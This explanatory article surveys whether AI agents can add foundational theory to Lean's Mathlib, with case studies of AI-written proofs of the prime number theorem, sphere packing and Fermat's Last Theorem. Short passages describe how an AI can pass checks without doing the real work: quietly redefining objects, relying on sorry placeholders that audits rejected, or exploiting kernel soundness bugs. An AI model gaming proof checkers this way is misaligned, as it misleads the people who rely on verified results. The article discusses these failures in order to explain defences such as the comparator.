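# Can AI systems extend formal mathematical libraries with new foundational theory on their own?

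## What a formal library is and what counts as adding new theory

A formal library is a collection of mathematical definitions and theorems in which a computer has checked every proof. Most recent work builds on Mathlib, a library written in the programming language Lean and reviewed and maintained by a community of mathematicians. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems, spanning much of the undergraduate and graduate curriculum. Large gaps remain, and proving a result about an object the library lacks requires first defining the object and proving basic facts about it. AI systems already write Lean proofs of research-level results. The question is whether they can also supply these missing definitions and basic theorems, the foundational theory of a field, without human help.

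The question matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not cause. The proof would be relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Researchers can't prove such a guarantee until the library can express its terms. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which has a formal core checked in Lean, the guarantee depends on the checking program, the correctness of the encoded definitions, and declared assumptions that link the mathematics to a real system.

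### Definitions, theorems and the kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in it as code, and a computer checks them. The example below simplifies entries from two pages of Mathlib's documentation, *Squares and even elements* and *Parity of integers*.

```lean
def Even (a : Int) : Prop := ∃ r, a = r + r

theorem even_add_self (m : Int) : Even (m + m) := ⟨m, rfl⟩

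theorem even_add (m n : Int) : Even (m + n) ↔ (Even m ↔ Even n) := sorry
```

The keyword `def` introduces a definition, here that an integer a is even if a = r + r for some integer r. The theorem `even_add_self` states that m + m is even for every integer m, and its proof, which follows `:=`, uses m as r. The theorem `even_add` states that a sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or neither is. Mathlib has a full proof of this theorem, but here the keyword `sorry` takes the place of the proof. A finished development contains no `sorry`.

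Lemmas like these make up a definition's API (application programming interface). They let people use the definition without unfolding it (going back to its literal wording). To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone can cite `even_add` without thinking about r. Imperial College London's *Section 6 : quotients* gives an extreme case. Lean hides how it constructs a quotient, the object that results from treating related elements as equal, and users could in theory prove everything about quotients from two theorems. In practice, it is hard to say where an API ends. One contributor in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's forum, attributes this to Mathlib being mostly a library for itself, so that its internal boundaries emerge only through constant revision.

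Mathlib's contributors chose to define an even number as a = r + r, which works wherever addition is defined. A programmer might instead have defined it as a number that leaves no remainder when divided by 2, which the contributors proved as a separate lemma for integers. In the source code shown on LeanSearch, a search site for Mathlib, they wrote only the definition of a square, a = r * r, and Lean generates `Even` from it by turning multiplication into addition.

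When someone completes a proof, Lean translates it into a term of its core logic and passes the term to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. The kernel checks each proof against the existing theorems and definitions, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls the environment. The rest of Lean helps produce terms, and according to the language's manual, the Lean Language Reference, bugs there do not threaten Lean's soundness. An AI model is also outside the kernel, so a mistake in its reasoning normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

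This arrangement lets mathematicians take seriously a proof that no person has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, checked the proof and a day later expressed "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

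The kernel is still software, and it has had bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) documents a fix for a soundness bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, claims that the kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Independently written kernels offer some protection because they seldom share a bug, but the protection is incomplete. Ramana Kumar, who found the bug fixed in Lean 4.32.2, showed that an attacker could combine it with an unrelated bug in nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust.

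### Axioms, statements and the comparator

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another makes related elements equal in a quotient, and the last is the axiom of choice. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a given theorem depends on, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference explains. For `even_add` as written above, the list would include `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. This check is useful because a theorem can look complete even though a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of one model's 44 compiled proofs on one benchmark because they relied on this kind of placeholder.

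None of this shows that a statement is faithful, meaning that it says what its author intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements." A correct proof can also use a wrong definition. People must therefore read the statement and the definitions it depends on, although these are usually far shorter than the proof.

An AI system can make a hard theorem easy to prove by quietly redefining an object in it. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a tool called the comparator for both. A person writes the target theorem in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI system submits a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. The comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both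 files, rejects axioms outside a permitted list, and replays the submission through the kernel. It can also run nanoda if asked.

The comparator's guarantee is weaker when the trusted file leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, gives the example of a challenge that leaves a statement P open and asks for a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if P does. The challenge's author wants P to be simply "true" or "false", but a solver can define P as the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, and the comparator will accept it. The developers therefore call for a further verifier, possibly a human one, whenever the solver supplies definitions. Adding theory to a library consists largely of supplying definitions, so this kind of automatic checking is not enough to verify it.

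### Known theory, reusable design and new theory

Autoformalization is the translation of written mathematics into checked formal code by an AI system. Some researchers describe their work as developing new theory when it is autoformalization of theory that is new to the library but has long been in books. Meek and colleagues describe their agents' work this way because Mathlib contains almost nothing on the numerical solution of differential equations, but the agents worked from John Butcher's published textbook on the subject.

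Sheaf cohomology, a tool of modern geometry, can illustrate the differences between three abilities that the phrase "new theory" covers. A sheaf assigns data to every open region of a space, such as the continuous functions on that region, so that pieces of data that agree where their regions overlap fit together into one. Its cohomology groups measure what prevents local solutions from combining into a global one.

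One ability is formalising known theory. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code a textbook proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. By this theorem, the cohomology groups of a sheaf on a Noetherian space (one that satisfies a certain finiteness condition) are zero above the dimension of the space. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no API for it, and lacked other theory that the textbook assumes. The agent wrote about 5,000 lines of Lean, which the kernel accepted.

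Designing definitions and an API that later work can reuse is a different task. The agent reached its theorem by repeatedly unfolding the definition of cohomology, which is enough for one proof but leaves little that others can use when they need cohomology for something else. A good designer would work out which few properties most later proofs will need and state them generally enough to cover unforeseen uses. This work can be slow even with a textbook to follow. Paulson (2025), in *The concept of definition*, recalls that no proof assistant had a definition of schemes, which are central to algebraic geometry, when the mathematician Kevin Buzzard took up formalization. Buzzard gave the task to a student. Paulson notes that some definitions in pure mathematics have so many layers that they take months.

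Devising new theory means working without an existing text to formalize. The mathematicians who created sheaf cohomology in the 1940s and 1950s, including Jean Leray and Alexander Grothendieck, had to see that a concept was missing, find a definition for it, and prove enough to persuade others that it was worth having. Translating their work into Lean, even with an excellent API, does not show that an AI system could have devised it.

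The boundaries between these abilities are sometimes unclear. *Autoformalizing the calculation of $\pi_3(S^2)$* (2026) uses the term "invisible mathematics" for the detail that a computer requires and that published proofs leave out. It reports that at several stages the targets were too hard for its agent, Codex, without expert guidance on how to handle this detail. Translation therefore requires some small inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) imagines "MathZero", a system that starts from the foundations alone and has to rediscover the rest. Such a system would devise theory for itself even where a text already contained it. Present models have learned from a great deal of published mathematics, so they need a stricter test, in which theory counts as new only if no text contains it.

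Deciding what to add also takes judgement. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) describes the gaps left near the end of one project. One was a conjectured fact that the development never used. Another was a standard duality theorem missing from the library, which the project added. A completeness theorem, which no certified result depended on, was left as a cited placeholder because proving it would have taken more work than it was worth.

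Mathlib's gaps also can't be filled by adding a few missing foundations. In a forum exchange, Commelin and Buzzard (2026) discuss a survey of about 250 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, in which Buzzard's group listed each definition that Mathlib lacked. No definition came up as many as twenty times, and many came up a few times each, so the survey did not produce the obvious targets Buzzard had hoped for. Bringing the library up to the level of current research would therefore take a very large number of separate definitions, which is one reason people want machines to write them.

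### Autonomy as a list of what people supplied

The word "autonomous" has no settled meaning in this literature. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the AI system runs one experiment after another without waiting for a person, but the researcher still provides an idea and outlines a plan. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies each system on five axes, including who selects the problem and who decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

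Six human inputs matter most when an AI system adds to a formal library: the target statement, the definitions, a source text, a blueprint, priorities during the run, and review afterwards. Each relieves the system of a different part of the work. A person who writes the target statement in Lean has decided exactly what to prove, and one who also supplies the definitions has made the choices that the comparator cannot check. A source text provides a proof in ordinary language.

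A blueprint provides more help than a source text because much of the design is already done. It is a detailed plan, written by people, that splits a proof into small statements and shows how they depend on one another, so that many people or agents can each work on a piece. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes one for the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers had worked through some of its pieces at weekends, and participants in a June 2025 workshop finished the rest in five eight-hour days.

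Human help in setting priorities during a run is easy to overlook because it can take just one sentence. Ilin and Nugent's agent kept hitting Lean's limit on the effort spent on one step and spent days raising the limit without getting a stable project. This ended when one of the authors told it to keep optimizing until everything compiled at the default setting, and it began to split large proofs into smaller lemmas. In the work on π₃(S²), one stage took several days of repeated prompting to "work very hard". People can also put such help into files that the agents load at the start of every session, so a run with no human messages in its log may still owe a good deal to people. Meek and colleagues state that their standing rules came to include content that people had earlier supplied through repeated prompts.

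Code can change substantially in review. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project working toward the classification of finite simple groups, returned eleven of the fourteen sections in one part of its source after their first review, although Lean had accepted the code. In Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written mathematics built on Mathlib, AI systems also do the reviewing, but people still write the roadmaps and the review rubrics.

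The table compares three efforts in which agents worked by themselves for long stretches. Two are the projects of Ilin and Nugent and of Meek and colleagues. For the third, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources.

| Human input | Ilin and Nugent | Meek and colleagues | Arnal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target statement | The authors wrote it in Lean | Agents wrote Lean versions of the book's statements | Experts wrote and audited it |
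| Definitions | The statement used Mathlib's; the agent wrote the others | Agents wrote those that Mathlib lacked | Experts wrote those in the statement; agents wrote the others |
| Source text | Excerpt from a textbook | Whole textbook | Excerpt with an informal proof |
| Blueprint | Proof outline from the textbook | A planning agent wrote instructions for each cycle | No plan beyond the informal proof |
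| Priorities during the run | The authors stepped in at times | A planning agent chose the next target | No human steering |
| Review afterwards | An expert spent a week on it, and agents then revised the code | AI judges graded statements; two authors regraded 20 | The comparator passed or failed each proof |

The benchmark agents had the least human steering of the three during their runs, but also the least say over what to define. Calling all of this "autonomous formalization" hides who chose the definitions, the input that bears most directly on theory-building.

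### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report covers one large development. According to Lean FRO's *About*, Anthropic announced one such development, a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, in September 2026. A case report can show that something is possible, because anyone with the code can rerun the check. But it doesn't show how often such attempts fail, and its account of what humans contributed usually comes from the team that did the work.

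The results of projects that take on a whole book or field are harder to overstate, because the book fixes the list of tasks. Butcher's text contains 175 statements, so Meek and colleagues could count how many their agents never completed. However, the book's author has already decided which concepts matter and in what order they come.

Arnal and colleagues gave nine models the same tasks and tools, no internet access and at most $200 per task, so differences in score reflect differences between the models better than a comparison of separate projects could. The drawback is that people had to fix the statements and their definitions beforehand. The grader also checks only whether the proof is valid, so an agent isn't penalized for introducing a clumsy auxiliary definition that no one would want to reuse.

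Someone has to read the code to notice that, as experts do in an audit. Expert audits are slow and depend on the judgement of very few people. In Ilin and Nugent's case, a single expert, who was also an author, reviewed the code before and after the revision.

We can see whether later work builds on an AI-written definition only if the definition is in a library that people use every day. Acceptance into Mathlib is a demanding test because its reviewers have to keep working with what they accept. The number of acceptances also depends on how much time the reviewers have and on their rules for AI contributions, so a low count does not necessarily mean low ability.

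Only trials of invention test directly for new theory, and they are the hardest to score. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a new definition, but someone then has to search the literature for a precedent and decide whether the idea was worthwhile. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers University mathematician who helped lead the prime number workshop, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting.

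## Case reports: three large theorems and the theory built to reach them

In September 2025 Math Inc's agent Gauss finished a proof of the strong prime number theorem in about 25,000 lines of Lean. Early in 2026 it proved which arrangements of spheres are densest in dimensions 8 and 24, in about 200,000 lines. In August 2026 a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines. Mathematicians had already published proofs of all these results, so the theory the agents added was already known. The projects differ in how much of that theory Mathlib lacked and how much of the planning humans did.

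### The strong prime number theorem

A convenient form of the prime number theorem uses the function ψ(x), which adds up log p for every power of a prime p that is at most x. By the theorem, the ratio ψ(x)/x tends to 1. The strong version also limits the error. For some positive constants C and c and every x ≥ 2,

|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C · x · exp(−c√(log x)).

In January 2024, Kontorovich and the mathematician Terence Tao challenged the Lean community to formalize this version. Volunteers in their project, PNT+, later proved the theorem with a weaker error term, but they were still stuck on the complex analysis needed for the strong one.

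The proof uses complex analysis to study the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), a function of a complex variable that encodes the primes. An integral of ζ′/ζ along a vertical line gives ψ(x). Moving the line to the left makes the error smaller, but the line must stay in a region where ζ has no zeros. In the classical zero-free region, it can move by about c/log t at height t. Ignoring smaller factors, stopping the integral at height T adds an error of about x/T, and the shifted line contributes about x · exp(−c log x/log T). These balance when log T is about √(log x), which gives the square root in the theorem. PNT+ had reached an error term with (log x)^(1/10) in place of the square root, which comes from a narrower region of width c/(log t)⁹.

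To establish the classical zero-free region, Gauss had to control ζ′/ζ near the zeros of ζ. This requires general theorems about functions on a disc, such as the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds the size of a function on a disc by its real part on a larger one. Gauss wrote four files for this proof, covering complex analysis, logarithmic derivatives, the zeta function and the zero-free region.

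The work took about three weeks and produced roughly 1,100 theorems and definitions. Math Inc credits Gauss with most of the statements and proofs, "with targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas and strategies." Poiroux (2025) explained the human contribution in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a thread on the Lean community's forum.

People wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of the informal proofs in it. The blueprint was unusually fine-grained, and forum member Adam Topaz remarked that most of its lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. Gauss worked mainly from the simplest lemmas up towards the theorem. When it failed on a statement, it analysed the cause, which might be a wrong Lean statement, a step that was too big, or an error in the informal mathematics. A mathematician then revised the blueprint, often by adding intermediate statements.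 One lemma about antiderivatives ended up depending on a network of smaller lemmas.

People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand, because Gauss sometimes formalized a lemma wrongly. Jason Rute, another member of the forum, gave a toy example. An agent that has to formalize 1/2 < 1 might type just that into Lean, which by default treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0. The kernel then accepts a proof of 0 < 1, which is useless to anyone who needs the fraction. Poiroux confirmed that Gauss had made such mistakes a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemma and sometimes used it. Faulty statements often could not be proved, and then a person had to step in.

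The last part of the proof also used three human-written files from PNT+, including the one for the main theorem. Math Inc changed a few statements in them, mainly the exponents, and had Gauss repair the proofs. Gauss can therefore fairly be called autonomous in proving individual lemmas once they were small enough, but the project as a whole cannot, because people supplied the target, the plan, much of the help along the way and the review.

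The theorem also needed few definitions. Rute counted about 30, all basic and some trivial. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for `structure` and `class`, the Lean keywords for bundling data and properties into a new kind of object, and found neither. He thought a human team would have introduced some on a project of this size. Another member replied that an agent will build abstractions if instructed to, so the absence may reflect how people used Gauss more than what it could do.

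Math Inc contrasted its three weeks with the 18 months PNT+ had taken. Rute pointed out that the volunteers had been learning Lean as they went, and that experienced formalizers had probably proved the basic theorem faster in other systems. He also doubted that the method would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof needs far more definitions. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort on Fermat at Imperial College London, said in the same thread that he would be "elated" if a company beat him to it, but he was unsure how well AI systems would handle definitions.

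### Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that do not overlap, and its density is the share of space they fill. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing in dimension 8 centres the balls on the points of a highly symmetric grid, the E₈ lattice, with density π⁴/384, or about 25 per cent. She and four colleagues then proved that the Leech lattice gives the densest packing in dimension 24.

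Both proofs use a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies introduced in 2003. It turns a question about all possible packings into a search for one function. Suppose f is a well-behaved function on d-dimensional space, its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative, f(0) = f̂(0) > 0, and f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r. Then every sphere packing in that space has density at most the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

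The argument is short when the centres form a lattice whose points are at least r apart. Let V be the volume of space per lattice point. The Poisson summation formula equates the sum of f over the lattice with 1/V times the sum of f̂ over the dual lattice. Every term of the first sum except f(0) is at most zero, so that sum is at most f(0). The terms of the second sum are never negative, so that sum is at least f̂(0). Hence f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, so V ≥ 1. The density of a packing with balls of radius r/2 is the volume of one ball divided by V, so it is at most the volume of one ball. In dimension 8 the right function has r = √2, and the bound is exactly π⁴/384.

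Viazovska's achievement was finding that function, which she built from integrals of modular forms. These are highly symmetric functions on the upper half of the complex plane. A Lean proof therefore needs Poisson summation in several dimensions, facts about particular modular forms, and careful estimates of integrals. Mathlib contained only parts of this theory.

For dimension 8, Gauss worked from a blueprint written by a human project, as it had for the prime number theorem. For dimension 24, it worked from the published paper and had to do more of the planning itself. This doesn't cleanly test whether Gauss can work without a blueprint, because the two proofs share most of their machinery and the dimension 8 development could serve as a pattern for the harder case.

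### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the result that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after he and Richard Taylor had repaired a gap in it. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize a more modern proof. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he likens his plan to formalizing the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles, about 150 pages, but not their references. He undertook to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, whereas the Claude agents reduced it to Lean's three standard axioms.

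Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to rule out those exponents. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for an odd prime p. Gerhard Frey proposed studying the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). This is an elliptic curve, so its points can be added together. Some points give zero when p copies of them are added together, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points. The pattern of permutations is the curve's mod p representation.

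The proof shows that such a representation would have impossible properties. A theorem of Barry Mazur implies that it is irreducible, meaning it contains no smaller representation. Wiles's argument shows that it comes from a modular form. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then replaces that form with another of level 2, where the level describes how much symmetry a form has. No suitable form of level 2 exists, so the solution cannot exist either.

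Wiles's part starts with the prime 3, where the Langlands–Tunnell theorem provides a modular form, and switches to the prime 5 when the mod 3 representation is unsuitable. It then compares two rings. The ring R describes every permitted way of lifting a representation to one that carries more information, and T describes the lifts that come from modular forms. Proving that R = T shows that every permitted lift is modular.

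Mathlib lacked most of the objects in this argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, contains Claude's list of what the agents built, which includes Hecke algebras, modular curves and their Jacobians, Néron models, finite flat group schemes, and Tate curves. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his formalization blog, Xena, Buzzard adds Fontaine theory, which the agents needed for part of the lifting argument.

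The agents developed these subjects only as far as the theorem required. They proved special cases of the results of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell, and according to Buzzard, their main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier human project, flt-regular, had already covered the smaller odd primes by formalizing Fermat's theorem for "regular" odd primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

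### What people supplied for Fermat

The human team wrote one line of Lean stating the goal theorem, and no mathematics. Dozens of agents wrote the definitions and intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof. For the opening reduction they followed the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and they adapted 106 files from that project and flt-regular. Those files are a tiny share of the more than 60,000 in the proof, but they include some of the work on the ring R, one of the harder parts.

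Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the run, occasionally set priorities. Anthropic's example is "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." A remark like this gives the agents far less help than Math Inc's mathematicians gave Gauss, because it names a subject and leaves the agents to decide how to define it and what to prove. But it still gives them an expert's view of which missing theory the proof depends on.

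Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check than many other targets because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A comparator can check the whole statement against Mathlib, and a poor definition of a modular curve in the proof cannot weaken the result, so nobody had to read the agents' definitions to trust the theorem. For a theorem about modular curves themselves, someone would have to read them, because a wrong definition would change the theorem's meaning.

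False intermediate statements could still waste a great deal of work, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last evening, for example, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The approving agent had assumed that two maps f and g into an elliptic curve must be equal if r·f = r·g for some number r. This fails in general, because adding a nonzero fixed point that becomes zero when multiplied by r changes f without changing r·f. The approving agent rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

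The agents were poor at estimating how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step marked as "weeks" in a little over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. They sometimes underestimated work too. One lemma marked as a few days' work turned out to need Ribet's theorem, which they had estimated would take months.

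### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that in several attempts before the successful run, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform used in the successful run, adds that the agents duplicated work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. That comes to some 700,000 lines, nearly thirty times the length of the prime number theorem project.

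A simple way to divide up a large proof is to leave a `sorry` wherever something is missing and ask many agents to fill in the gaps. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) explains why this breaks down. When one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other. Two of them may formalize the same lemma in incompatible forms, so neither can use the other's work.

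Their platform, Prove2Me, stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C, which nobody has proved yet. An agent can submit a proof of A that imports the statements of B and C, which still end in `sorry`. B and C then become open tasks. Another agent can work on B without downloading or compiling anything about A. Once B and C are both proved, the platform marks A as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after the platform accepts it, so nobody can break the proof of A by changing the statement of B.

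The statements and the links between them form a dependency graph. An agent that has just started or lost its place can check the graph to see which tasks are open and what depends on them. The graph serves as a shared memory, which the earlier attempts lacked. Because statements and proofs are in separate files, Lean also has much less to compile at each step.

Each statement has a plain-language description that agents can search, and they have instructions to look for an existing theorem before adding a new one. They can also submit a disproof. In an earlier project on the platform, on a graph theory result called the sensitivity conjecture, one agent disproved a statement that another had proposed to use. The agent that had proposed it added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

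On an ordinary Prove2Me project, people check the goal, the definitions it depends on and a list of milestone lemmas before the agents begin. In the Fermat run, the agents wrote and checked the intermediate statements themselves, so those statements received less human review than the platform's designers recommend. This was less risky than it would have been for a theorem with its own specialised vocabulary, because the goal can be stated in elementary terms.

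It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the platform. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* presents the two rounds as a controlled comparison in which the same model failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it. Anthropic does not say that the model stayed the same, and the later run also had a new harness for coordinating the agents and some usable code from the earlier runs. In about six weeks, contributors with ordinary subscriptions completed several other projects on Prove2Me, including a proof about matrix completion that took nine agents 16 days and 81,000 lines. Chen and colleagues caution that these cases cannot separate the effect of a better harness from that of better models, because both changed at once. Still, Anthropic's account of how the early attempts broke down suggests that coordination was a real obstacle.

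Prove2Me also led to repetition. Agents could find and import each other's main theorems, but each proof file contained its own supporting lemmas. In Claude's assessment, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Automatically generated preambles, which keep each proof's environment fixed, take up 31 per cent of the code by size. Part of the proof's length therefore comes from how the agents divided the work.

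### Size and cost

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems from the platform and about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside the proof files. Anthropic estimates that the model produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, or about 460 for each line of the finished proof. A line of Lean is rarely close to that long, so most of the output must have been reasoning, checking and abandoned attempts.

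The Fermat proof has 13 million lines and about 562,500 statements, including local lemmas, for an average of 23 lines per statement. Counting only its 29,511 theorems gives 440 lines each. The prime number theorem project also averages about 23, with 25,000 lines for about 1,100 theorems and definitions. The agents reached Fermat by writing about five hundred times as many arguments and keeping them connected, rather than by making each one much longer. The comparison is rough, because the Fermat count includes many repeated lemmas and the line count includes boilerplate. Without the boilerplate, the average is 19 lines.

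Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web calculated that six billion tokens would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem, at Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic would have paid less than list price for its own computing, but the estimate leaves out input tokens, staff time and possibly the failed attempts. By comparison, Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years, though it also pays for work other than a finished proof.

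Smaller theorems cost much less to formalize. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

### Checking the proof

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, the proof had not yet been checked end to end. The platform compiles each proof against only the statements it imports. One agent, replying to a team member's excited question, warned against announcing the result before an independent recheck. The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform the next morning and built the whole proof as one Lean project the day after that. The proof then passed the comparator, and nanoda accepted every declaration after the team made small changes to speed it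 up.

Buzzard repeated part of this himself. He compiled the code, which he measured at over 13.4 million lines, and ran the comparator on it successfully. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

He also considered whether the agents might have cheated by exploiting a bug in Lean. According to The Next Web, he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines, which he read and found to define a convenience command. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely because the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs. This search addresses a different risk from the kernel checks, but it is weaker evidence because it relied on an agent to find the suspicious lines.

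He writes in Xena that the result tells us "essentially nothing" as mathematics. He was already 99.9 per cent sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, and the formalization follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. He is much more impressed by what it shows about autoformalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects them to start checking new research as it appears and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

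In a comment for Anthropic, he also said that code from autoformalization is now "robust enough to be built upon", because later layers of the proof rest on earlier ones. This answers much of the doubt he and Rute had expressed eleven months before. The agents handled a proof full of difficult definitions and used those definitions thousands of theorems later. But the only users were other agents working towards the same theorem, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

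The table sets out the human inputs to the three projects.

| | Strong prime number theorem | Sphere packing | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target statement | Adapted from a human project | Taken from the blueprint (dimension 8) and the paper (dimension 24) | One line of Lean from the team |
| Definitions | About 30, all basic | The blueprint described the main ones in dimension 8 | Agents wrote them and adapted some human files |
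| Source text | Informal proofs in the blueprint | Published proofs | A 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof |
| Blueprint | People wrote it and refined it as Gauss worked | People wrote one for dimension 8 | Agents made the plan, except for the opening reduction |
| Priorities during the run | People broke up steps when Gauss got stuck | Unclear | Occasional short comments |
| Review afterwards | People checked critical statements | Unclear | The team and Buzzard ran checking tools |
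| Lines of Lean | 25,000, in three weeks | 200,000 | 13 million, in 11 days |

### Limits of the three cases

The companies that built the agents also chose the theorems and decided when to announce them. Anthropic is open about its failures on Fermat but does not say how many there were. Even a full count would not show how the same system would do on a similarly difficult theorem chosen by someone else. Claude selected most of the excerpts in the timeline, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematical claims in them.

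All three theorems also had good written proofs, and the agents working on Fermat could draw on more than the exposition they followed. In one excerpt, an agent tries to remember why Wiles's argument needs special care at the prime 5. It recalls numbered results from several papers, gets some details wrong, and eventually reconstructs why the difficulty is harmless. This takes mathematical skill, but it also depends on decades of published work on this proof, which would not exist for a theory nobody had yet devised.

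The agents sometimes found their own methods. When one got stuck classifying certain objects on a modular curve, it switched from a geometric approach to an algebraic theorem of John Milnor's. This solved a local problem with a known theorem, and the overall argument and its central concepts still came from the literature.

A fixed target also made it clear which theory to build and when to stop. An agent could tell that a definition was good enough because the next proof went through, and the run ended when everything the final theorem depended on had been proved. Someone building a library has no such signal. Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators to define a space of automorphic forms, a generalisation of modular forms, and prove that it is finite-dimensional. His plan allowed him to assume that result because it had been known since the 1960s, but he wanted some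 of the objects in its proof to be in Mathlib. An agent whose only goal was Fermat's Last Theorem would have had no reason to do this work.

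## Projects that formalise a whole book or field

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could stop developing a subject as soon as the next proof succeeded. Agents that formalise a textbook have hundreds of targets, and a definition in an early chapter has to work for theorems that come much later. Six projects published in 2026 try to formalise a single book, a collection of books or a research field.

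*FormaTheoria* distinguishes ordinary theorem proving from autoformalizing a single statement and formalizing a theory. In ordinary theorem proving, people supply a statement τ and a context Γ of definitions and theorems that Lean has already accepted. The prover has to find a p that Lean accepts as a proof of τ in that context, written Γ ⊢ p : τ. Autoformalizing a single statement also requires writing τ. Formalizing a theory requires building Γ too, and a mistake in Γ affects every later statement that uses it.

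A book also has no single final theorem to limit the work, so an agent can keep adding correct lemmas that nobody needs, or do the easy exercises and leave the hard theorems. Both happened in the projects below.

### One book, with one agent or thousands

In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) used one coding agent at a time to formalize much of James Munkres's textbook on general topology. He worked in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory. Its core library covered basic set theory and numbers, so the agent had to define all the topology itself.

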